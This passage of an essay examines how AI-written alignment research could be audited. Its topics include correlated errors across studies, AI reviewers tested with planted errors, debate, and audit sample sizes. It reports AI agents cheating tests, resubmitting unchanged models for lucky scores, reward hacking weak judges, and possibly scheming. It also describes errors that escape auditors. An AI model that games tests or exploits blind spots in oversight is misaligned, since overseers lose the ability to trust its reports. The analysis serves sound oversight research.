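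The older figures for invented data and undisclosed changes may well be too high for current agents, since Kirgis and colleagues found nothing hidden or misrepresented with Claude Opus 4.8. But the model's papers still had faults of design and interpretation, which matter most for alignment, and a better model wouldn't necessarily remove a selection fault caused by how a system is built. Newer models should also make better auditors than the older model used in the detection experiment.

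Stronger models may make fewer mistakes. Developers have commercial reasons to work on this, because customers in every field need AI work they can trust. Carlsmith takes some comfort from that, since a method that helps people judge AI research in biology could also help with alignment. He adds that such a method might arrive too late if companies automate AI research first.

Training may reduce the number of errors but leave mostly those that reviewers can't see. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 30 contain an error that reviewers can see and another 10 contain one that they can't. If developers train away 90% of the visible errors and none of the invisible ones, the number of flawed papers falls from 40 to 13. That is a large improvement, but reviewers could easily become overconfident, because they now find errors in only 3% of papers when the true rate is 13%.

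The tasks will probably get harder as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect stronger agents to design more elaborate experiments, and the models those agents study to become capable of more kinds of misbehavior. They also note that bad behavior seems to increase on harder tasks. When the coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

People might also protect themselves by trusting AI research less. If reviewers know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they can give a hundred AI papers only as much weight as a few human ones. That would make a disaster less likely but lose much of the benefit of delegation. Reviewers would still need to know how much less weight to give AI research, and the audits don't provide an estimate of this for the step from tests to real use.

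A more philosophical objection is that people shouldn't demand proof of alignment before delegating anything. Scientists constantly rely on results they haven't checked and often couldn't repeat. They can do this because others can challenge those results and hold the researchers responsible. On this view, it's better to ask under what conditions people can safely delegate.

The argument separates deciding what counts as misaligned behavior from testing for it. In the honesty study, an agent can easily count lies once someone has decided whether a misleading but literally true answer is a lie. No set of rules will cover every case, so an agent that decides what counts needs some discretion. People could give it that discretion if it can handle cases the rules don't settle, behaves predictably in unusual ones, and lets people correct it when they find a mistake.

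This standard is more realistic than proof and avoids the circular problem of needing an aligned model to build one. But people need evidence that the conditions hold, and some of it is hard to get. To know that an agent will behave predictably in unusual cases, they have to generalize from the cases they have tested, which is the same step that caused trouble in the honesty study. And an agent that accepts every correction can still be unreliable if people don't notice its mistakes.

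## What happens when many results support one safety decision?

A laboratory deciding whether to deploy a new model will draw on many results, perhaps hundreds, from behavioral tests, experiments on models with planted faults, and measurements of the model's internal workings. Auditors can check each paper separately, but somebody still has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment. That step can go badly wrong even if every paper passes its audit.

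Each paper may state its own uncertainty correctly, but if one is wrong, the others may be wrong for the same reason. An assessor who treats the papers as independent evidence then counts some of that evidence several times. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. Comparing each paper with its code and logs won't reveal the failure, because it depends on what the papers have in common.

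### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming. Agents run ten studies on it. The model passes each study with probability 0.9 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming, and it passes all ten. If the studies are independent, each pass divides the odds of scheming by three:

odds of scheming = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.9)^10 ≈ 0.000004

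The chance of scheming is now about 4 in a million.

But suppose all ten studies rest on the same assumption. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers all assume that the "persona selection model", a theory of why AI agents behave as they do, is correct. Say there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the model passes each study with probability 0.9 whether it is scheming or not. Then:

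odds of scheming = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.95 × 0.3^10 + 0.05 × 0.9^10) / 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0125

The chance of scheming is about 1.2%, roughly 3,000 times higher, although the results are the same. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the assumption is false, which has about a 6% chance after ten passes. If the assumption is false, the studies provide no evidence about scheming, so its chance is still 20%, and 20% of 6% is 1.2%.

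More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 1.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.2% |

The 5% is made up, but even if the assumption has only a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance of scheming is about 60 times higher than the 4 in a million calculated for independent studies.

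Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this happens with any very low estimate of risk. An expert's calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The real risk is then just over one in a million. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. It would be surprising if assumptions about a new kind of AI model were much less likely to be flawed.

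More passing results can even make a conclusion less likely to be true. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a laboratory testing whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes it positive 90% of the time regardless of origin. With these rates, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five straight positives. It then falls to about 62% after twenty, because a test with a 30% error rate would hardly ever give twenty positives in a row without the additive.

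The ten studies would show the same pattern if a false assumption made the model pass 99% of the time instead of 90%. The chance of scheming would fall to 2.0% after five passes, then rise to 2.9% after ten and 6.1% after twenty.

### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error:

- Agents may have the same weights, training data and training process. For example, if the same flawed model scored their answers during training, they will all have picked up its biases.
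- Human reviewers may have the same biases.
- Studies may use the same methods, assumptions and concepts.

The best measurements concern the agents. In an experiment that *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports, ten agents running the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Across several models, the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for what k sources are worth if their errors follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ:

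number of independent sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.68, even a thousand agents would be worth less than 1.5 independent ones.

Mixing models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

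These figures depend partly on how much agreement analysts expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that excess agreement can almost disappear with a different baseline. For instance, people who have never met may give the same wrong answer to a misleading question. But a smaller excess is less reassuring for a safety decision, because ten studies misled by the same evidence are all wrong, whether or not their agreement counts as excess.

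None of these experiments measured errors in alignment research, but there is some evidence that research agents have similar ideas. Left to themselves, the agents in both Anthropic studies settled on similar methods. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. Agents that start from similar ideas will tend to overlook the same things, even if those ideas are right.

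There is less evidence about human reviewers. Reviewers of FARS papers often disagreed, so they don't all make the same mistakes. But reviewers who disagree about scores can still share a blind spot, as physicists did about the aether.

Shared methods are the easiest links to spot, since papers usually list their methods. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that comparing papers two at a time isn't enough. Three studies could be unrelated in every pair, yet knowing whether any two are right would tell you whether the third is. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relies on the model being unable to do this fails at once.

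### How a flawed metric spreads

Bowkis and colleagues point out that once agents propose metrics as well as optimize them, any flaw in a metric will affect every later study that optimizes it.

Suppose an agent invents an honesty score that counts misleading but literally true statements as honest. Other agents try 150 training methods and keep the one with the best score. That method may well teach the model to mislead people without lying. Fifty later studies could build on it and confirm that it works, and their numbers would be correct and reproducible.

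A flaw in a shared benchmark is worse than an ordinary shared assumption, because the agents' search favors methods that exploit the flaw. When agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark, their winning method had almost no effect on a second one. The method would have looked successful in fifty studies if they had all used only the first benchmark.

Mistakes can also spread through citations. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as a confirmation. An auditor can catch this only by tracing each claim across papers to the original experiment.

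### From one model to its successor

In the delegation plan, a model that passes its assessment helps research the next model. If people deploy Agent 1 because of an overconfident assessment, every study it works on for Agent 2 shares another assumption, that Agent 1 is honest and competent. People who think the chance of scheming is 4 in a million will probably leave this assumption out of their calculations.

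Reusing the same tests makes the problem worse. Suppose ten generations of models each have a 20% chance of scheming before testing, and each passes the same ten studies. If all the studies are independent, the chance that any of the ten models is scheming is about 4 in 100,000. If they all rest on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, that chance is about 29%.

The long run of passes is suspicious, because working tests would probably have failed at least one of the ten models. If each generation's studies rested on a different assumption, each with a 5% chance of being false, the figure would be about 12%. These numbers are pessimistic in one respect, because they leave out anything people learn from using the earlier models.

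### Mapping the dependencies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. A belief network is a diagram with a box for each uncertain claim and arrows from each claim to the claims it affects. For the ten studies, one box would represent whether the model is scheming and another whether the assumption holds, with arrows from both to each of the ten results. With the probabilities above, the network would give 1.2%.

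If nobody thinks to include the assumption, though, the same network gives 4 in a million. The network also becomes hard to fill in as it grows. A result that depends on whether the model is scheming and on ten yes-or-no assumptions could need 2,048 separate probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses a network of this general kind to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, treats related indicators as independent because relations between correlated variables are much harder to specify. It acknowledges that this is unrealistic and risks double counting.

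A network can at least distinguish evidence that serves as backup from claims that must all hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. Treating the parts as independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Shared errors would help in this case. If each part is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all seven are true is only 70% when they are independent, but 95% when they are all true or all false together. Shared errors weaken the combined support from the ten studies, because each study is supposed to provide backup if others are wrong.

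Engineers have proposed belief networks for safety cases since at least 2015 (*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*), but *Safe AI* (2022) warns that these networks can give implausible results. Bowkis and colleagues don't report a test on alignment research.

In a simple artificial setting, Shao and colleagues tested whether language models can combine related reports. Two sources each gave three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers told the models how closely a source's reports depended on each other, so the correct answer could be calculated exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source could be worth as little as one report, if they were copies, or as much as three independent reports, if their errors were unrelated.

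A common fix is to tell the model to count each source once. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases. It took their answers from almost exactly right to typically about 21 percentage points off the correct probability. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the errors were unrelated and helped when the reports were copies. A blanket rule therefore can't replace knowing how closely the results depend on each other, and nobody can simply tell the assessor that for a real body of research.

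### Using methods that fail in different ways

After the ten studies, one more passing result, from a study that doesn't rely on the shared assumption, would cut the chance of scheming from 1.2% to about 0.4%. A second set of ten studies instead, relying on a different assumption with a 5% chance of being false, would cut it to about 0.06%. But if both sets also rely on a deeper assumption with a 1% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would fall only to about 0.3%.

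Deeper assumptions of this kind seem common. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, including weak-to-strong training, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others complemented each other well, but six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaved differently outside the situations it had trained on. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and didn't run experiments. They compared ways of training models, so the result applies only by analogy to ways of testing them.

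The Petri audits of the agents' deception fixes showed that the fix that scored best on the benchmark was no safer than a middling one. This is a small practical example of a second method exposing a weakness in the first.

### Condensing the research

People could also base the decision on a few key papers, which would be easier to check. But if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

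Bowkis and colleagues propose what they call compactification, in which an agent would periodically produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would give the new studies a higher score.

A condensed version scores well by agreeing with the original research, even where that research is wrong. If the ten studies share a false assumption, a perfect condensed version would lead readers to the same wrong conclusion, and the chance of scheming would still be 1.2%. The benefit would come from how people used the time they saved. If they examined the assumption and reduced its chance of being false from 5% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.25%, which is lower than any number of similar studies could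 bring it.

Bowkis and colleagues list compactification as future research and don't report testing it. A useful test would be to plant a false assumption in a collection of papers and see whether people find it more often in the condensed version than in the original.

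## Can AI systems do the checking?

Researchers also plant errors in papers to test AI reviewers, which are language models that critique research. If AI reviewers could catch the errors in AI-written alignment research, a laboratory could delegate much of the checking along with the research. AI reviewers already catch many errors, often for less than a dollar a paper, but some errors get past all of them.

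### One hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 types, ranging from statistical slips to unsupported causal claims. AI models found his first set too easily, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. He then gave the papers to several general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, and used a language model to match their comments to the planted errors.

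The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors at about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers registered their plan in advance and reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had measured many things and reported only what worked.

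Several of the worst faults in alignment research would also be omissions, such as nine unreported training runs or a harmful side effect that nobody measured. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain. The AI reviewers overlooked missing disclosures even in psychology, where such disclosures are fairly standard. Alignment research has fewer conventions of this kind, so its omissions are probably harder to spot.

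Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments about other problems were right.

### The same agent with better instructions

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. They ranged from subtle, such as a changed second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

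One of the twelve reviewers was Claude Code, an agent that can run code and look up papers. It caught 34.4% of the errors in the machine-learning papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 73.3% when given detailed instructions, using the same model and tools.

| Instructions to Claude Code | Machine learning: errors caught | Machine learning: false flags | Astrophysics: errors caught | Astrophysics: false flags |
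|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 34.4% | 7.4% | 28.8% | 7.4% |
| 471 words | 66.7% | 12.0% | 53.1% | 16.7% |
| 5,946 words | 73.3% | 6.8% | 61.0% | 3.5% |

The false flag rate is a share of all the flags the agent raised on copies without planted errors, so it is not comparable with the earlier false positive rates, which were shares of sound papers. A panel of language models and some automatic checks determined which flags were false.

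In the astrophysics runs, the agent given the one-sentence request only read each paper and replied, while the agent given the full instructions wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims. The 471-word version was little more than a list of the kinds of error to look for, but it produced most of the improvement.

Those were the same four kinds that the researchers had planted, so the result, like that for the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, may be too optimistic for errors that nobody thought to list. A laboratory can tell an AI reviewer to look for unreported runs, but not for an unforeseen fault in an honesty test.

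Even detailed instructions don't guarantee that an agent will do every check. Claude Code could have looked up the references in the astrophysics papers but never did, and it caught 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve cited papers every time, caught 46.7%. If a check matters for every paper, a laboratory should build it into the procedure.

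The benchmark leaves out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questionable interpretations because these often have no agreed right answer. In alignment research, these are also the faults that oversight is most likely to miss.

### Reviewers that read the code

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, each as its authors had submitted it. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of the papers. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and, for about three quarters of the papers, the code.

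The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. But about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have kept out some weaker ones.

Reading code was one of the AI reviewers' main strengths. They found bugs, data leakage, and mismatches between the method described in the paper and the code. In a paper on modeling electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 noticed that a formula in the text didn't match the algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. None of the other reviewers had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes so long.

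This is part of an artifact-level audit, and AI reviewers could make it routine. However, the reviewers in this study had the submitted code but no record of abandoned runs.

The scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. They also complained that the reviewers reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-pollution study for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation. AI reviewers overlook real omissions and also report false ones, so someone has to check each claim that something is missing.

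### How much does pooling help?

A second reviewer helps only when it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and r is the correlation between which errors they catch. Then:

share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

On astrophysics, Skepthical missed 29.4% of the errors and Claude Code with full instructions missed 39.0%, and their misses had a correlation of 0.27. By this formula, about 17% of the errors would get past both. That is much lower than either's own miss rate, but higher than the 11% expected if their misses were independent. Across six reviewers or groups of reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54.

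The gap grows as more reviewers join. Litvak lists results for eleven systems. If every error were equally hard to find and the systems erred independently, all eleven together would miss practically none of the 100 errors, but they missed seven. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors.

Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When they paired criticisms of the same paper from two AI reviewers, the two made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together raised 46%. If the three had been independent, they would have raised about 61%.

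None of these studies used papers by AI scientists, so they don't show whether a reviewer tends to overlook the errors of a research agent running on the same model. Such a tendency would matter a great deal to a laboratory that uses its own model for both jobs.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. AI reviewers might be worst at catching the most common types, in which case a score of 71 out of 100 would overstate how well they do on real papers. Litvak suggests that if reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors of a given type, we should assume real papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers find. This correction doesn't work for types that reviewers never catch, because it would mean dividing by zero.

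Planted errors may also leave clues that natural ones do not. When someone changes a number in a finished paper, the rest of the text still fits the original number. But if an AI scientist makes a mistake early in a project, everything it writes afterward may be consistent with the mistake. In the honesty study, an agent that counted misleading answers as honest would report the same wrong rate in the abstract, the tables and the conclusion.

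### Debate, step by step

A person decides the right answer, whether by planting an error or by rating a criticism as an expert. People can't do this reliably on hard-to-supervise tasks. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such tasks. One is scalable oversight, a set of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, often by splitting it into easier questions.

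The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of Bowkis, and colleagues proposed in 2018. For the honesty study, it could go like this:

1. A laboratory asks whether the study shows that the model will be honest in use.
2. Two equally capable AI debaters take opposite sides.
3. The debater arguing "no" attacks the weakest step in the argument, perhaps the claim that the model couldn't recognize the 500 situations as tests.
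4. The other debater defends that step. They go back and forth until they disagree about something small enough for a person to check, such as whether the model mentioned a test in one of its answers.
5. A judge decides this point, and with it the debate.
6. During training, the winner receives a reward, so the debaters should learn to make arguments that survive an attack.

The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If so, people don't have to follow the entire argument, as long as they can judge the point that decides it.

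Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these smaller questions, such as how relevant a model-organism experiment is, will still be fuzzy. Existing methods assume a single person can answer each small question correctly, but even experts may disagree on the fuzzy ones. Splitting up the work still helps if each question is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

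They also object to how debate recombines the answers. Debate treats an argument like a proof, which fails if any step is wrong, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities. In the earlier example of ten studies with a shared assumption, a judge could assess each study correctly and still badly underestimate the chance of scheming. A debater could point out the assumption, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely it was to be false.

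### Does debate work in experiments?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but it did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements.

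This is encouraging because the debaters knew more than the judges, as they would in alignment research. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% people would get by guessing. The researchers also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise could easily have been due to chance.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but adding AI judges brought no significant gain. When similar AI judges discussed a question as a group, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the opposite happened in diverse groups.

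*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, another criticizes the solution, and a weaker model judges it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points without judges rejecting many more right ones.

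In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique provided almost all the benefit. Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate, but measuring whether the critic is better requires problems with known answers. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

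Those two studies used debate without training the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on math problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

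For alignment research, the stability matters more than the extra two points. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate achieved this only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favored longer arguments. The researchers acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a flaw clearly. They also think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. In a similar experiment that they cite, by Wells and colleagues, the critic did learn to win with spurious objections.

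All three experiments used questions with known answers, which let the researchers tell whether debate helped. None tested debate on an alignment research task that is hard to supervise.

### Training on easier tasks

The other proposal is to train agents on tasks people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. Skills sometimes carry over surprisingly well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model only on math problems, with automatic checks of its answers. The model's score rose from 26.5% to 64.2% on a chat benchmark and from 58.5% to 82.9% on a coding test.

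However, the model's score on a benchmark of difficult science questions stayed at 43.4%. Training it to copy worked math solutions, instead of having it practice with automatic checks, left its chat score almost unchanged at 25.5%. Many people would probably have expected math practice to help more with science than with chat. The researchers could see otherwise only because they had a score for each subject. The model started without chat training, so some of the gain may have come simply from learning to answer questions.

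Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers can't measure whether a skill carries over to a task that nobody can grade. Good performance on chat or creative writing isn't enough evidence that it does, because people can grade those tasks fairly well. Developers need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to grade the hard task itself.

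*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a framework for such a theory. In ordinary learning theory, the question is how many examples a learner must see before it will probably do well on new examples of the same kind. Here the question is how many proxies the learner must see before it will do well on the whole family of proxies, each of which has its own examples, scoring rule and passing score.

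To illustrate what such a guarantee could offer, suppose an agent passes all 59 new tests that researchers drew at random from a large family of honesty tests. They can then be 95% confident that it would pass at least 95% of the family. This confidence extends to real use only if the family represents real use well. *Alignment via Generalization* acknowledges this limit. Its guarantees depend on how well the proxies represent the goal and on assumptions about how the proxies the learner has seen relate to the others.

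Laboratories could combine the two proposals by training an agent on an easier task and using scalable oversight to check whether the skill carried over. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on research projects that people finished after the agent's training data ends. Researchers could train agents on different easy tasks, ask them to judge the projects as they stood before completion, and compare their answers with what people eventually found. Older models would have more projects available because their training data ends earlier. But people managed to answer all of these research questions, and whether a future model will be honest when it has real power may be harder to judge than any of them.

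## How much auditing would delegation need, and who could do it?

If AI reviewers can do only part of the checking, people have to do the rest. Keeping up with FARS alone would take about 17 full-time experts, assuming each paper gets two five-hour reviews. The experts would also need access to the evidence they have to check.

### What an auditor needs

To find the faults in the honesty study, an auditor would need:

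- complete logs, including those of failed and abandoned runs;
- the code exactly as the agent ran it;
- the raw outputs, such as the model's 1,500 answers;
- the plan as it stood before any results came in;
- scores from an evaluator that the agent doesn't control;
- permission to run the experiment again, and the computing power to do it.

Logs help only while they faithfully record what the agent did.

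The two Anthropic studies already had most of these:

| What the auditor needs | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-failures study |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Kept outside the agents' workspace, so agents couldn't delete them by accident | Full record of each agent's work, including its written reasoning |
| Code | Snapshots in shared storage | Snapshot with every result, and any edit needed fresh approval |
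| Raw outputs | Agents submitted predictions for scoring | Agents submitted the trained model for scoring |
| Plan frozen before results | Not required | Required for every method |
| Separate evaluator | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to rerun | Public code and datasets | Public code and benchmarks |

A laboratory might hesitate to freeze plans, because Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. An agent that has to follow set steps can't run a quick test of a doubtful idea first. But the agents in the ten-failures study could change direction after every result, as long as they wrote down each method before training with it. That seems a small burden for knowing what they intended.

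FARS also kept good records. Tang and colleagues point out that when an agent both runs the experiments and reports on them, people can't easily tell afterward whether it departed from the plan. The software that controls FARS therefore gives the agent one part of the plan at a time and keeps its own record of progress. It saves each task's output as soon as the task ends, so the output survives even if the project later fails.

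Rerunning experiments may be fairly practical, because the machine time is modest even when a person would not have time to inspect every method. Chen and colleagues write that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. At about half an hour each, however, training all 1,601 methods again would take around 800 hours on one graphics processor, or five hours on a cluster of 160, the size FARS used. Scoring would add to this. Reruns would also deal with the most common kind of cheating in that study, found in 26 of the 39 flagged cases, in which the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

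Auditing will take more resources than it does now. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and a laboratory could not easily repeat hundreds of experiments that long.

### How many auditors would keep up with one system?

FARS wrote its 166 papers in 417 hours, or almost ten a day. Fifty-five people then took 23 days to review 140 of them, or about six a day. Forty-five of the 140 got only one review.

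Suppose that every paper gets two reviews and that each takes five hours, including the time to go through the logs and code:

166 papers × 2 reviews × 5 hours = 1,660 hours

A person on a 40-hour week works about 99 hours during FARS's 417-hour run. At that rate, reviewing its output takes about 17 people for as long as the system runs.

Five hours is an assumption, but probably not too high. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent almost six hours per paper just rating other people's reviews of *Nature*-family papers. If a proper audit took 20 hours, FARS would need about 67 people.

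The audit would also cost more than the research. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, ten hours of review comes to $1,500 a paper, compared with about $1,120 for FARS to write it.

Finding the right 17 people would also be hard. FARS wrote about 67 different topics, and a reviewer may need months of work on a topic to recognize a faulty design. The few alignment researchers with that experience presumably have their own research to do.

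AI auditors could reduce the workload by selecting which papers people review. If 28% of papers are flawed and detection rates are about the same as in the published detection experiment, an AI auditor with the logs and code would flag about 56 of the 166 papers. Two five-hour reviews of each flagged paper would take 560 hours, a third of the original workload. But no person would read the other 110 papers, and about ten of those would be flawed.

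### How large a sample is enough?

Auditors could instead check a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Let p be the share of results that are flawed and s the chance that an auditor finds and confirms the fault in a flawed result. A random audit then turns up a confirmed fault with probability p × s, and the chance that n audits turn up none is:

(1 − p × s)^n

To be 95% confident that the share of flawed results is below p, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives:

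n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

The automated auditor that Luo and colleagues first tested caught 78% of flawed projects when it had the logs and code. With s = 0.78 and p = 1%, n is about 385. The table shows how n grows with a stricter standard or a weaker auditor.

| Share of flawed results to rule out | Perfect auditor (s = 1) | s = 0.78 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 38 | 300 |
| 5% | 60 | 77 | 600 |
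| 1% | 300 | 385 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,850 | 30,000 |

Random auditing is attractive mainly because the sample doesn't have to grow with the amount of research, as long as it remains a small part of the whole. If FARS ran for a year at the same pace, it would write about 3,500 papers, and 385 random audits would cover only 11% of them. If it wrote ten times as many papers, 385 audits would still be enough.

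All 385 audits have to come back without a confirmed fault, though. To allow for one confirmed fault and still rule out a 1% error rate, an auditor needs about 610 audits. If 28% of papers were flawed, the auditor would find the first fault after about five audits on average, so the formula is useful only for a very reliable system. For a less reliable one, an auditor can estimate the error rate by dividing the share of audits that confirm a fault by s. If 20 audits out of 100 confirm a fault, about 26% of the results are probably flawed.

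False alarms also add work. Luo and colleagues' first auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects, so a sample of 385 sound papers would produce about 115 flags for people to investigate. If those people dismissed one real fault in five, s would fall from 0.78 to 0.62, and the sample would have to grow to about 480.

The sample also has to be random. The FARS reviewers chose papers that suited their interests, so even their large audit isn't a random sample. A laboratory has to start a new sample when it switches models, because the old sample came from a different system.

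### Errors the auditor can't see

If an auditor cannot recognize a certain kind of error, s is zero for that kind, and the audits will find no such errors, however large the sample or common the error.

A mixture of errors that the auditor can and can't detect is more dangerous, because the auditor catches some and so seems to be working. Suppose 5% of results are flawed: 0.2% of all results have a mismatch, which the auditor catches 78% of the time, and 4.8% have a mistaken conclusion, which the auditor never catches. An auditor who assumes that s is 0.78 for every kind of flaw does 385 audits. There is a 55% chance that they all come back clean, in which case the auditor wrongly reports, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of results are flawed.

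Bowkis and colleagues expect training to remove mainly the errors that people notice. If so, an auditor who measured s on last year's errors could be much too confident about those that remain.

A laboratory can measure s by planting known errors in some projects, mixing those projects with ordinary ones without telling the auditors which are which, and counting how many of the errors the auditors find. If they find 39 out of 50, the best estimate of s is 0.78, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.65. A cautious laboratory would use the lower figure, which raises the required sample from 385 to about 460.

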